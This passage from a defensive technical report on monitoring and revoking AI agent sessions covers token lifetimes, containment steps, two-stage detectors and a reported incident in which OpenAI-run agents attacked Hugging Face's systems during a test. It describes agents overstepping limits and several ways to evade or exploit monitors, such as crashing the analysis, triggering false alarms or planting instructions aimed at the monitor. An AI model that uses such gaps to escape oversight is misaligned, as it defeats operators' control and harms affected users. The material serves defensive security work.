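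At 100,000 sessions a day and 12 calls per session, checking every call would mean about 14 checks a second, which is a modest load. But the tools would then depend on the authorization server. If it went down, they would have to refuse all calls or accept tokens they couldn't check.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. The draft also treats each renewal as a chance to check the agent again, so a monitor could end a session by having the server refuse to renew the agent's credentials. According to the draft's record, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

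Kasselman and colleagues advise against fixed API keys, which usually last a long time and are hard to replace. If several agents share a key, revoking it cuts them all off. The draft also forbids giving the language model access to credentials, since a prompt injection could make the model reveal them. The agent's application should hold them instead.

### Telling other services that a session has ended

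An agent may use tools from several companies, each with its own record of the session. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages that one service can send to others when a user's or a program's access should change. The "session revoked" message identifies the session and can include the time of revocation and a reason. It can also identify a combination, such as a user and a device, and then it applies to every matching session.

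A revocation message ends a session only if the receiving service finds the session in its own records and refuses further requests. The message still helps with self-contained tokens, because a tool that keeps a list of revoked sessions can reject a token that looks valid.

The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page lists CAEP as one of three specifications approved in final form in September 2025. The rules for making different companies' products work together are still in draft. The July 2026 draft, *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), requires every "session revoked" message to give a reason for the administrator. In September 2026 the working group decided to revise the draft and restart its review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*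 (2026).

The draft's minimum requirements may be too coarse for agents. Services must be able to recognise a user by email address or account name, but they don't have to recognise an individual session's identifier. If all the support agent's sessions run under one account, a service that supports only the minimum might end all of them because of one alarm.

### How many calls get through

The number of calls an attacker can make depends on how long the monitor takes to detect the attack and how long the tools take to stop accepting the token. Suppose someone hijacks the support agent at the start of a five-minute scoring window and makes 60 calls a minute. The monitor scores the window as soon as it ends and revokes the session. In the worst case, the application has just received a new access token:

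| How the tool handles the token | Time from hijacking to last accepted call | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a 60-minute token until it expires | 65 minutes | 3,900 |
| Accepts a 5-minute token until it expires | 10 minutes | 600 |
| Checks with the server, but stores each answer for a minute | 6 minutes | 360 |
| Checks every request | 5 minutes | 300 |

If the revocation comes at a random point in a 60-minute token's life, on average the token has 30 minutes left and the attacker makes 2,100 calls. All these figures assume that the server refuses to renew the token. If the refresh token still works, the number of calls has no upper limit.

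A 60-minute lifetime isn't unusually long. Tulshibagwale and colleagues call an access token short-lived if it lasts 60 minutes or less, although their definition is for services that subscribe to security messages, not for agents.

A faster monitor helps little if its decisions don't reach the tools. Reducing the scoring window from five minutes to one would cut the first figure in the table only from 3,900 to 3,660, but the last from 300 to 60. An operator with 60-minute tokens should therefore address the token lifetime before improving the detector.

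If the monitor waits 20 minutes for a person to approve each revocation, the attacker can make another 1,200 calls in every row of the table. This is the main argument for revoking sessions automatically, but it applies only to harm that builds up with each call. If the attacker needs just one call, such as a large payment or a deletion, even the fastest revocation in the table is too slow. The operator has to protect the tools for such actions in advance, for example by always requiring approval.

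### The AWS containment sequence

AWS recommends an automatic sequence of three steps for an agent whose anomaly is severe enough, followed by a controlled way to restore it:

1. Save a forensic snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Attach a policy that denies everything to the agent's role, which is the identity that holds its permissions in Amazon's cloud. The role itself stays in place so that investigators can examine it.
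3. Send a quarantine notice to the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they switch to a safe fallback.
4. Restore the agent through a recorded procedure that needs authorization from more than one person.

The second step affects everything that uses the role. If all the support agent's sessions share one role, a single false alarm stops the whole support desk. In the earlier example, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.01% made ten wrong revocations a day, and with a shared role each would cause an outage. Revoking a single session automatically therefore requires a separate credential for each session, or a gateway that can refuse one session's requests and let the others through.

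The policy also covers only permissions inside Amazon's cloud, so the support agent's token for an outside email service would keep working until the operator revoked it separately.

#### Whether to take the snapshot first

AWS puts the snapshot first because containment can destroy evidence in the agent's memory, such as a planted instruction that the agent was following. But the agent keeps its authority until the snapshot is complete, a drawback AWS doesn't discuss. If the snapshot takes two minutes, an attacker making 60 calls a minute makes 120 more calls, on top of the 300 in the best case above.

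The two goals conflict less than the sequence suggests, because denying an agent's requests doesn't erase its memory. A gateway could refuse the session's calls immediately and leave the process running while the monitor takes the snapshot. However, the agent might react to the refusals, for instance by shutting down or by retrying until the original instruction drops out of its memory. Freezing the process as soon as the gateway starts refusing calls would prevent this, since a frozen program keeps its memory but can't act. The snapshot would still miss some evidence, such as connections that close when requests fail.

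For the support agent, blocking first seems better. One more minute of access could expose dozens of customers, and a gateway that records every call with its arguments and results already has most of the evidence. Taking the snapshot first makes more sense when the agent can do little harm and the operator has no other record of what it read. If a thief is using the agent's key from another machine, waiting for the snapshot gains little, because the agent's memory contains no record of the thief's calls.

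Whoever takes the snapshot should also treat it as sensitive, since it can contain customer records and any tokens the application held.

### Sub-agents with their own credentials

An agent can pass work to another agent, which may pass some of it to a third. Suppose the support agent hands refunds to a refund agent, which asks a payment agent to send the money, and each has its own credential. If the monitor revokes the support agent's credential, the other two agents may still have valid credentials and may still be carrying out a hijacker's instructions.

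Revoking an agent's OAuth token doesn't reliably revoke its sub-agents' tokens. The standard's rule about related tokens applies to tokens from the same grant, and whether a sub-agent's token qualifies depends on how the server issued it. If ten sub-agents have new 60-minute tokens and each makes 60 calls a minute, they could make 36,000 calls after the operator revokes the parent's token.

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose separating what an agent may do at most from what it may do now. A sub-agent's maximum is the set of operations that everyone above it in the chain has passed down. Its current authority is the part of that set that also passes two tests: the operation must fit the present mode of this branch of the work, and it must fit a policy that takes into account the condition of the agents further up. In symbols, with *D* for the maximum, *C* for the operations the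 mode allows and *K* for those the policy allows:

current authority = *D* ∩ *C* ∩ *K*

A security alarm can therefore reduce the current authority but never extend it beyond *D*. The three modes are normal, restricted and jail, which allows only a few harmless operations.

In the refund example, the payment agent might be allowed to read payment records and make payments. When the monitor flags the support agent, the policy could block the payment agent from making payments but still let it read records, without changing its credential. The payment agent could still process refunds from another department as normal, because those belong to a different branch.

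An alarm also affects agents higher in the chain. If the payment agent reads a malicious message, the system reassesses the refund agent's work on that branch but does not treat the refund agent as compromised everywhere. Cascading revocation would be less selective, since it would end all the work of every agent it reached.

The design needs a trusted record of who delegated what to whom, a checkpoint that every call must pass through and that can refuse it, and current information about each relevant agent. If that information is missing or out of date, the system refuses the operation by default. This prevents an attacker from escaping restrictions by silencing the monitor, but a broken monitor could stop every payment, a loss of availability that Khan and Syed acknowledge. The design doesn't cancel calls already in progress, so a payment that has left the gateway may still go through.

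Agent-ZTA is a formal model with worked examples, and Khan and Syed haven't tested it in experiments. It shows which rules would restrict sub-agents consistently, but not how fast a working system would be or how often it would block legitimate work.

### A laboratory test of automatic revocation

The most direct test of automatic revocation for AI agents so far is in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), which used a small system on Google Cloud with a mock database of records. A gateway cut off a client within a third of a second. The trigger was a login to a decoy server that no legitimate client had any reason to use, not an anomaly score.

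The test gave the attacking client a valid token, so that only revocation could stop it. When the client logged in to the decoy, the decoy sent an alert and the gateway blocked the client. The first refused request came at most 303 milliseconds after the login began. The token was still valid, but the gateway refused it because of the client's identity. A second, legitimate client then made 100 requests, all of which succeeded.

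At 60 calls a minute, 303 milliseconds is less than the average one-second gap between calls. If every request passes through a gateway, enforcement therefore adds almost nothing to the earlier delay budget. An operator using anomaly scores would still have to wait for the scoring window, which this test didn't include.

The figure comes from a single run. An earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds, also in one run. The 100 successful requests came from one client after one revocation, so they show only that the gateway could separate two clients. Ghifiardi didn't test how often it would do so under heavy traffic or with a realistic mix of benign clients. The gateway kept its list of blocked clients in memory, so a restart would presumably have erased it.

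In another experiment, the gateway revoked a legitimate agent for using a planted key, which had been left where an attacker would look for a real one. The agent already had the correct key in its instructions. But it opened a debugging page, found the planted key and used that instead, so the gateway blocked it as designed.

This happened in one of three runs in which a language model controlled the legitimate agent. In another run, the agent reached its time limit before doing much, so the experiment can't give a useful estimate of the rate. The experiment does show that a trigger can produce false alarms even if a human user would have no reason to set it off.

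### What a wrong revocation can damage

A wrong revocation can leave a transaction half finished. Suppose the support agent sends a customer an $80 refund and then marks the order as refunded. If the monitor revokes the session between the two calls, the customer has the money but the database still shows the refund as owed. An agent that reads the ticket in a later session may send the refund again.

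The payment tool can prevent duplicate refunds by treating a second refund for the same order as a repeat of the first. The gateway could instead let the agent finish the pair of calls before blocking it, but this would give an attacker one more call. Preventing duplicates in the tool is safer because it works for crashes as well as revocations.

Other services may also depend on the agent. If a warehouse waits for the support agent to confirm changes of address, it may hold parcels back or send them to the old address. The fallback AWS recommends could pass these tickets to staff. This works for a single session, but if the whole agent stops, staff would receive tickets from about 70 sessions a minute. Then the only realistic fallback may be a message telling customers to expect a delay.

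Attackers can exploit the monitor as well. Someone could send a ticket that asks about 40 orders, knowing that the agent will look them all up and appear abnormal. If each session has its own credential, revocation ends only the session handling that ticket, but if all sessions share a role, one ticket could shut down the support desk. A cap on revocations per hour wouldn't prevent the shutdown, because it takes only one revocation.

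An attacker might also try to send the gateway a false alert. Ghifiardi's gateway accepted only alerts with a valid signature and rejected any that were repeated or more than 30 seconds old. The system also refused a forged alert from the attacking client. These checks can't stop an attacker who makes the agent behave in a way that triggers a real alert.

If a gateway identifies clients by network address, blocking one client also cuts off any others that share its address, as clients in the same office often do. Giving each agent its own key to prove its identity avoids this.

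### Responses short of revocation

A monitor can do less than revoke. The milder responses cost less when they are wrong, so by the cost rule described earlier they need less evidence:

| Response | What the agent can still do | What someone has to undo after a false alarm | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | everything | nothing | one unusual score |
| Slow down | everything, but fewer calls a minute | some delay | an unusually high call rate |
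| Require approval | ordinary calls; risky ones wait for a person | a queue of requests | an unusual score and a request for a risky tool |
| Make read-only | look things up | missing replies and updates | signs of unauthorised changes |
| Pause | nothing until someone resumes the session | late work and expired connections | several signals from different sources |
| Revoke | nothing with its old credentials | lost access and half-finished work | stolen credentials, or an attempt to use a forbidden tool |

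These pairings are a matter of judgement, and no experiment described here compares the six responses. Ghifiardi recommends narrow and reversible responses for agents, but tested only a revocation that expired automatically after 15 minutes.

Slowing an agent down works well when the danger comes from the number of calls it makes. If the gateway holds a suspicious session to the support agent's usual 12 calls a minute while a person spends 20 minutes checking it, an attacker gets 240 calls instead of 1,200. The quarter-end batch job, which normally makes 30 calls a minute, would take two and a half times as long but would still finish. The pH system for Unix used delays for the same purpose. Delays don't hinder an attacker who already works at the usual pace.

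Requiring approval suits an agent with a few dangerous tools. The support agent could keep answering questions about deliveries while its refunds wait for approval. Staff have to spend time reviewing the requests, though, and people who approve hundreds of harmless ones may stop reading them carefully.

Read-only access prevents wrong refunds and deletions, but it isn't always the stronger restriction. A hijacked support agent that can no longer send email may have no way to pass customer data on, but a thief who holds the database key only needs to read the data. The monitor should therefore match its response to the suspected harm instead of always moving one row down the table.

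An agent's calls fail or wait whether its session is paused or revoked, but only revoking invalidates its credentials. A pause at the gateway leaves them valid, so work can resume quickly, but anyone who has the credentials and can reach the tools without going through the gateway can still use them. A pause is therefore enough if the agent seems stuck in a loop, but the session should be revoked if its credentials may have been stolen.

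Two CAEP messages could carry some of these decisions to outside services. One reports that a session's risk has changed to low, medium or high, and the receiver could respond with logging, approval or a pause. The other updates the information a token carries about its holder, such as the holder's role. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale let each service decide how to respond. The interoperability draft doesn't cover either message, so an operator would need to check that each outside service supports them.

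A monitor can also combine responses. For example, it can slow the session and hold its refunds at the first unusual score, then revoke the session if a second source confirms the problem.

### Restoring access

After a false alarm, the operator wants the agent back quickly, but restoring it automatically is risky if the alarm was real. Suppose the monitor blocks a hijacked session for 15 minutes, as Ghifiardi's gateway did, and then takes five minutes to detect it again. An attacker with a working token could make 300 calls in each 20-minute cycle, or 900 an hour, which is a quarter of the rate without blocking. Ghifiardi later changed the gateway so that a new alert renewed the block. A monitor based on anomaly scores could also extend the block if the session keeps sending requests while blocked.

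AWS recommends that several people approve an agent's restoration, which prevents a hasty return but takes time. In the earlier example with 14 revocations a day, two people spending 15 minutes each on every case would need a total of seven hours a day. An alarm at night might also keep the agent offline until morning.

This is a good reason to treat a single session differently from the whole agent. A support session lasts about a minute, so there is little point in restoring it. The operator can hand its tickets to a person, since giving them to a new session would probably set off the same alarm. The operator can then require approval from several people only after shutting down the whole agent.

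Before the agent's access is restored, someone should find out what triggered the alarm and check the trace for half-finished transactions. If the agent's credentials may have been stolen, it needs new ones, because removing the block would make the old ones work again. At first, the agent could have read-only access or need approval to use risky tools.

AWS also recommends testing containment every quarter, including isolation, fallbacks and evidence capture. An operator could use these tests to measure the time between an alarm and the last call each tool accepts. This would reveal any tool that still accepts calls from a revoked session before an attacker finds it.

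## Reports from organisations that monitor agents

Several companies now monitor working agents for unusual behaviour, but none of those described here reports using Isolation Forest to revoke sessions. Google and Snowflake screen every session with a check that uses little compute, then have a more capable model examine the suspicious ones. The security company CrowdStrike has announced a behavioural baseline and a kill switch. The performance figures come from the companies and cover false alarms better than missed attacks.

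### Google's statistical first pass

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection was in private preview in September 2026, and customers have to ask for access. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models search the logs for unusual sessions.
2. A slower analysis examines the flagged sessions, gives a verdict and explains it.
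3. A final analysis goes through individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

The first layer resembles the monitor described so far, although Google doesn't name its methods. The second layer uses a language model, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*.

In the example, an inventory agent has a tool that lists products. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the tool from a new starting point until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. This may involve no errors or explicit breach of policy. The first layer flags the session because it contains so many similar calls. The language model then classifies the exchange as systematic scraping of the catalogue. The resulting alert has "Critical" severity and a probability of 95%, and recommends slowing or blocking the tool for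 that user and restricting bulk access.

A statistical first pass is well suited to detecting scraping because scraping raises the call count. It would probably miss a wrongly promised refund, so the promise would never reach the language model, which could have interpreted it.

An operator could use the 95% figure in the cost rule described earlier, which needs the probability that a session is compromised, but would first have to check it against investigated cases. If the figure is accurate, about 95 of every 100 alerts with that probability should be correct. Google's overview does not include this comparison, a recall rate or a false-positive rate.

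#### Whether it revokes anything

Google's service reports anomalous sessions but doesn't revoke them. It sends its findings to Security Command Center, where a company's security staff can review them. The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't delay the agent, but it can't stop the call it is analysing.

Customers can add blocking themselves. According to Help Net Security, an application can fetch the findings, compare their severity and probability with its own thresholds, and refuse later tool calls or halt a later turn of the conversation. Refusing calls inside the application leaves the agent's credentials valid, so an attacker who has copied them can keep using them.

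Even a block on later calls can come too late. If the catalogue has 10,000 items and each call returns 100, the agent needs 100 calls to copy it, which take less than two minutes at 60 calls a minute. Google describes its assessments as "near real-time", but one that took three minutes would arrive after the agent had copied the whole catalogue.

The service also needs more data than many operators collect. Its logs must include the text of prompts and responses, which the default OpenTelemetry settings leave out. The agent must run on Google's platform and use Google's development kit, and someone must switch the analysis on. A company with agents on several platforms would therefore also need other monitors.

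Google is working on a way for customers to define their own anomalies, using plain language and fixed rules, and to test the definitions on past traffic. Before turning on a rule against bulk lookups, the support agent's operator could use this to count how many of last quarter's ordinary sessions, including the quarter-end batch job, the rule would have flagged.

### What a second stage changes

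A second stage can remove most false alarms without a language model having to read every session. Take the support agent's 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of them compromised, and a first stage with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It passes on 9 compromised sessions and about 1,000 benign ones. Suppose a language model then confirms 8 of the 9 and wrongly confirms 2% of the benign ones:

| | Compromised sessions | Benign sessions | Precision |
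|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10 | 99,990 | |
| After the first stage | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | 8 | 20 | 29% |

If the language model costs five cents per session, reading the flagged sessions costs about $50 a day, compared with $5,000 for reading everything.

The second stage can't raise recall, however, because it checks only what the first stage flags. An operator can therefore set a looser threshold for the first stage than they would accept for revoking sessions. Each extra false alarm from the first stage costs a few cents rather than interrupting a session.

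The improvement also depends on the two stages making different mistakes. A call count and a language model probably do, because only the language model reads the text. But if the model mostly relies on the same signal, for example by treating a high call count as proof of scraping, it will also flag the batch job. An attacker may also have written some of the text the model reads, so a planted instruction could target the monitor as well as the agent.

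### Snowflake's trials

Snowflake, a cloud data company, monitors the agents its own staff use and has published the most detailed figures on two-stage detection in practice. A lightweight model first dismisses the sessions it classifies as benign. A stronger model then examines the rest with additional context, such as the user's role and permissions.

Snowflake has the first stage return supporting evidence and a short rationale with each decision, so it is probably a small language model. It isn't an Isolation Forest, so the results apply to two-stage monitoring in general and can't show how well a statistical baseline would do the same job.

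In two posts, Snowflake reports these figures. A trajectory is its term for the ordered actions in a trace:

| Data | Amount | What the detector flagged | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of flagged sessions | 610 flagged sessions | all 610 | 21 confirmed, 2 possible, 26 needing more context, 561 authorised |
| Engineering staff | about 12,000 trajectories | 3 people | 1 confirmed, 2 doing ordinary development |
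| Security testers, over three weeks | about 6,000 sessions | every tester at first, but no final alerts | authorised testing |
| Daily production | about 18,000 trajectories | under 0.2% | no figure given |

#### The 610 flagged sessions

Reviewers confirmed 21 of the 610 sessions, or 3.4%. If all 28 open cases also proved real, the share would rise to only 8%. The 561 authorised sessions included permission checks, troubleshooting and defensive security reviews, which use many of the same techniques as an attack.

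Snowflake found that neither the technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. An operator therefore can't avoid revoking legitimate sessions just by acting only when the model is very confident. The model may correctly identify a permission check but lack the context that the engineer was supposed to run it.

Revoking all 610 sessions would have interrupted about 27 authorised ones for every confirmed detection. Leaving out the open cases, this would be worthwhile only if a correct revocation prevented at least 27 times as much harm as a wrong one caused. Some of the confirmed cases were attempts that had already failed, so revoking those sessions would have prevented less harm.

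Snowflake cautions that these results don't measure production accuracy, because the detector selected the sessions, the reviewers applied a conservative standard, and 26 cases remained unresolved. Snowflake also doesn't report how many sessions the detector screened to find the 610. The share wrongly flagged would be about 9% if it screened 6,100 sessions, but about 0.09% if it screened 610,000. The detector looked mainly for people using agents for cyberattacks, so the review provides little evidence about agents that go wrong without anyone directing them.

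#### Engineers and security testers

In the trial with engineering staff, Snowflake expected ordinary work and used the group as a control. The detector flagged three people, and further analysis confirmed one case, in which an agent had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two were developing software in a way that resembled a search for machines on a network.

One correct alarm out of three is a much higher share than 21 out of 610, but it doesn't show that the detector improved, because the first figure counts people and the second counts sessions. The two posts also describe the detector's scope differently and don't establish which trial came first. With only three people flagged, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 1% to 91%.

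In the trial with security testers, whose job is to imitate attackers, the detector initially found risky activity for every tester. It issued no alerts after taking into account what they had permission to test. A monitor that used only tool names and call rates would have lacked the context to make that correction.

But a trial in which all the activity turns out to be authorised can't measure recall. Permissions can also hide an attack, because someone who hijacked a tester's agent and attacked only systems on the approved list might look just like the tester. The list therefore has to come from a source the agent can't change, for the same reason that the support agent shouldn't label its own sessions as batch jobs.

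#### False alarms and missed attacks in production

At 18,000 trajectories a day, a flag rate below 0.2% means fewer than 36 flags a day. If nearly all of Snowflake's trajectories are benign, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.2% either. Isolation Forest had far higher false-positive rates, from 5% to 78%, in every earlier experiment except Gordon's. If each flag takes 15 minutes to investigate, 36 flags would take nine hours of staff time a day, which a large company could manage.

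A detector can easily achieve a low flag rate if its recall is low, though. One that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero. Snowflake's figure of 98.2% accuracy for a fast model, mentioned in a list of plans, has the same problem. If only 0.2% of sessions were bad, a detector that classified every session as benign would be 99.8% accurate.

Snowflake had three reasoning models independently review every trace, including the sessions its detector had dismissed, and people looked at the cases where the models disagreed. That is better than checking only the alarms, but Snowflake doesn't report recall from this check. The check would also miss any attack that all three models classified as ordinary work.

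Having people review a random sample of dismissed sessions would avoid that weakness, but it takes a lot of reading. If reviewers found no attacks among 3,000 dismissed sessions, up to 0.1% of such sessions could still be attacks, by the rule of three. At Snowflake's volume, that is as many as 18 a day. Planting simulated attacks among the ordinary sessions takes less work and measures recall directly, though only for the kinds of attack the testers think of.

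#### When the monitor itself fails

Snowflake also says its detector should treat missing data, empty answers and unreadable results as failures, never as benign verdicts. The system queues them for another attempt or records them as exceptions. This matters for any monitor that controls access. If the support agent's monitor scored a crash as zero, an attacker could escape it by sending a ticket so long or badly formatted that the analysis failed.

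Snowflake splits long sessions into overlapping pieces and combines the findings into one result for the session. Without the overlap, if an agent read a customer's records at the end of one piece and emailed them at the start of the next, neither piece would contain both actions.

In these trials, Snowflake treats each finding as a reason to investigate, and it doesn't describe automatic revocation. It presents the 610-session review as preparation for enforcement in its gateway.

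### CrowdStrike's baseline and kill switch

CrowdStrike comes closest to advertising the full sequence from baseline to shutdown. In November 2026, it announced Agent Insider Threat Detection (CrowdStrike, 2026), which learns the normal behaviour of every agent and of the person who runs it. It flags deviations even when the agent hasn't broken a rule. Other AI agents then investigate across the customer's computers, accounts and cloud services. According to CrowdStrike, they reach a verdict in seconds, and a kill switch terminates the agent.

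This is a vendor's account of its own product. The announcement includes no error rates or explanation of how the baseline works. Other features were available that day, but CrowdStrike listed the baseline feature for the fourth quarter, so customers couldn't yet have tested the whole sequence.

Modelling the owner as well as the agent could help explain behaviour that a baseline for the agent alone can't. A sudden export of records by the support agent is less suspicious if its owner has just started a migration project than if the owner hasn't logged in for a week. But CrowdStrike also adds the agent's deviations to the risk scores of its owner and the machine it runs on, so a false alarm about the agent could bring suspicion on a person who did nothing unusual.

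The kill switch was available immediately, but an authorised administrator has to trigger it, according to a separate CrowdStrike announcement. The software then stops the agent, prevents it from restarting on the chosen machines and cuts off its access to the company network. Blocking the restart avoids the mistake AWS warned about, in which operators stop a process that can start again. CrowdStrike doesn't mention invalidating the agent's credentials in the announcement, so a stolen token for an outside email service might keep working.

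Another CrowdStrike product does revoke access automatically, according to the company. Continuous Identity for AI Agents, announced in June (CrowdStrike, 2026), grants permissions only when an agent needs them and withdraws them when a companion product detects manipulation or misuse of permissions. The companion product inspects prompts and intent, so the trigger CrowdStrike describes isn't a departure from a behavioural baseline.

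A customer might be able to connect the baseline to an automatic response, because CrowdStrike's automation software lets security teams choose anything from human approval to fully autonomous action. Whether an automatic response would be wise depends on the false-positive rate, which the company hasn't given.

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, made a similar objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He compared the kill switch to a brake, because a driver still has to decide when to press it. Parnes also works for a security vendor, but the experiments support his objection. Ghifiardi's gateway blocked a client in a fraction of a second, while most of the anomaly detectors tested on agents either missed many bad sessions or flagged many benign ones.

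According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, a rival product, Trust3 AI's Agent DOS, has a kill switch that can activate automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold. This matches the last two steps of the monitor described at the start, but TechRadar doesn't explain what goes into the score or how often it is wrong.

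### Detection and containment in the Hugging Face attack

An attack in July 2026 gives some idea of how long detection and containment can take outside a laboratory. During an internal cybersecurity test, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The published accounts give these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents attack Hugging Face's production systems |
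| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI finds an attack in its own systems and starts revoking credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke other credentials and learns that it already has |

Hugging Face detected the attack with its own monitoring system, which used language models to separate important signals from routine activity in security records, according to SecurityBrief UK. Connecting several of those signals revealed the attack. The Google and Snowflake systems also rely on a language model's judgement, but they analyse traces from the agents' operator, while Hugging Face's system analysed security data from the company under attack.

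Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The attack had begun the previous Saturday, so detection probably took at least two days. Hugging Face then took another two days to end the attack, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

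At the support agent's example rate of 60 calls a minute, a hijacked agent could make about 173,000 calls in two days, against 3,900 in the worst case with a five-minute scoring window and a 60-minute token. This suggests that the time people need to understand an attack can matter far more than the lifetime of a token. The comparison doesn't estimate what the agents in the incident did, because the incident involved a different kind of system.

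OpenAI took longer to act, although the agents were its own. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it had been affected too when Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI began revoking credentials on 19 July, eight days after the attack started. It realised that the two incidents were the same only the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they no longer worked.

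Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports signs weeks before the attack, and therefore well before the first revocations on 19 July. For an operator, the useful measure is therefore the time from the first sign to the last accepted call. Raising an alarm within a minute achieves little if nobody connects it with an agent and its credentials. OpenAI plans better monitoring and a more centralised response process, according to its technical report.

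Outside researchers have checked only part of this history. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The dates of OpenAI's response fall outside that period, so they come from the companies' own statements. OpenAI also worked with outside advisers to check its understanding of the incident (OpenAI, 2026). One of them, CrowdStrike, now sells tools for stopping rogue agents.

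### What security teams report

Few organisations seem to stop agents automatically. In January, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. When an agent exceeds its task, 11% reported blocking it automatically, 38% reported requiring human approval first, and 24% reported only keeping a record, according to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*.

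The 11% who reported automatic blocking correspond to about 46 people. This isn't the share of organisations that revoke sessions on an anomaly score, because the respondents could include someone whose gateway simply refuses any tool not on a fixed list, even if the company has never built a baseline. Blocking one action also doesn't end the session.

Abnormal AI surveyed 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour, IT Brew reports. Abnormal AI sells security software based on behavioural analysis, so it has an interest in the subject. Patricia Titus, a security executive at the company, blamed poor records of which agents an organisation has and who is responsible for them. Without those records, an operator can't build a separate baseline for each agent.

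Some agents may not exist long enough to have a baseline. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, a security chief gives the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The team might see the network traffic and still be unable to tell which agent caused it. If the company creates a new agent for each job, no single agent would build up enough sessions, so the operator would have to pool the agents' histories by task.

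Nearly half of respondents called their organisations "not at all effective" at setting and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five chose "very" or "extremely effective". Part of this split may reflect real differences between agents, but the survey can't separate those from differences in how strictly people judge their own work.

About 72% of respondents thought that their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software identities than from people. That is hard to reconcile with another finding, that 76.2% kept baselines for human logins but only about half did so for AI agents. IT Brew also reports that 87% considered behavioural baselining mostly or fully in operation, but that question covered users and systems in general, so the figure could include companies with a mature baseline for logins and none for their agents.

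Surveys like these can show what security teams believe and which practices they claim to follow. They don't measure recall, because a team doesn't know about the attacks it missed, and a team with no alarms may have a poor monitor or no attackers. They are more informative about daily difficulties, which respondents experience themselves. Respondents most often cited false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use of baselines, both of which also appear in the experiments.

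Just over half of the respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours after detecting an anomaly to finish the investigation and repairs. The question covered all kinds of anomalies, and a team may cut off access long before it finishes. But if it left the support agent running for the whole four hours, a hijacker making 60 calls a minute could make 14,400 calls. An operator who doesn't trust the monitor enough to let it revoke sessions can still have it slow the agent down or hold its riskiest calls during that time.
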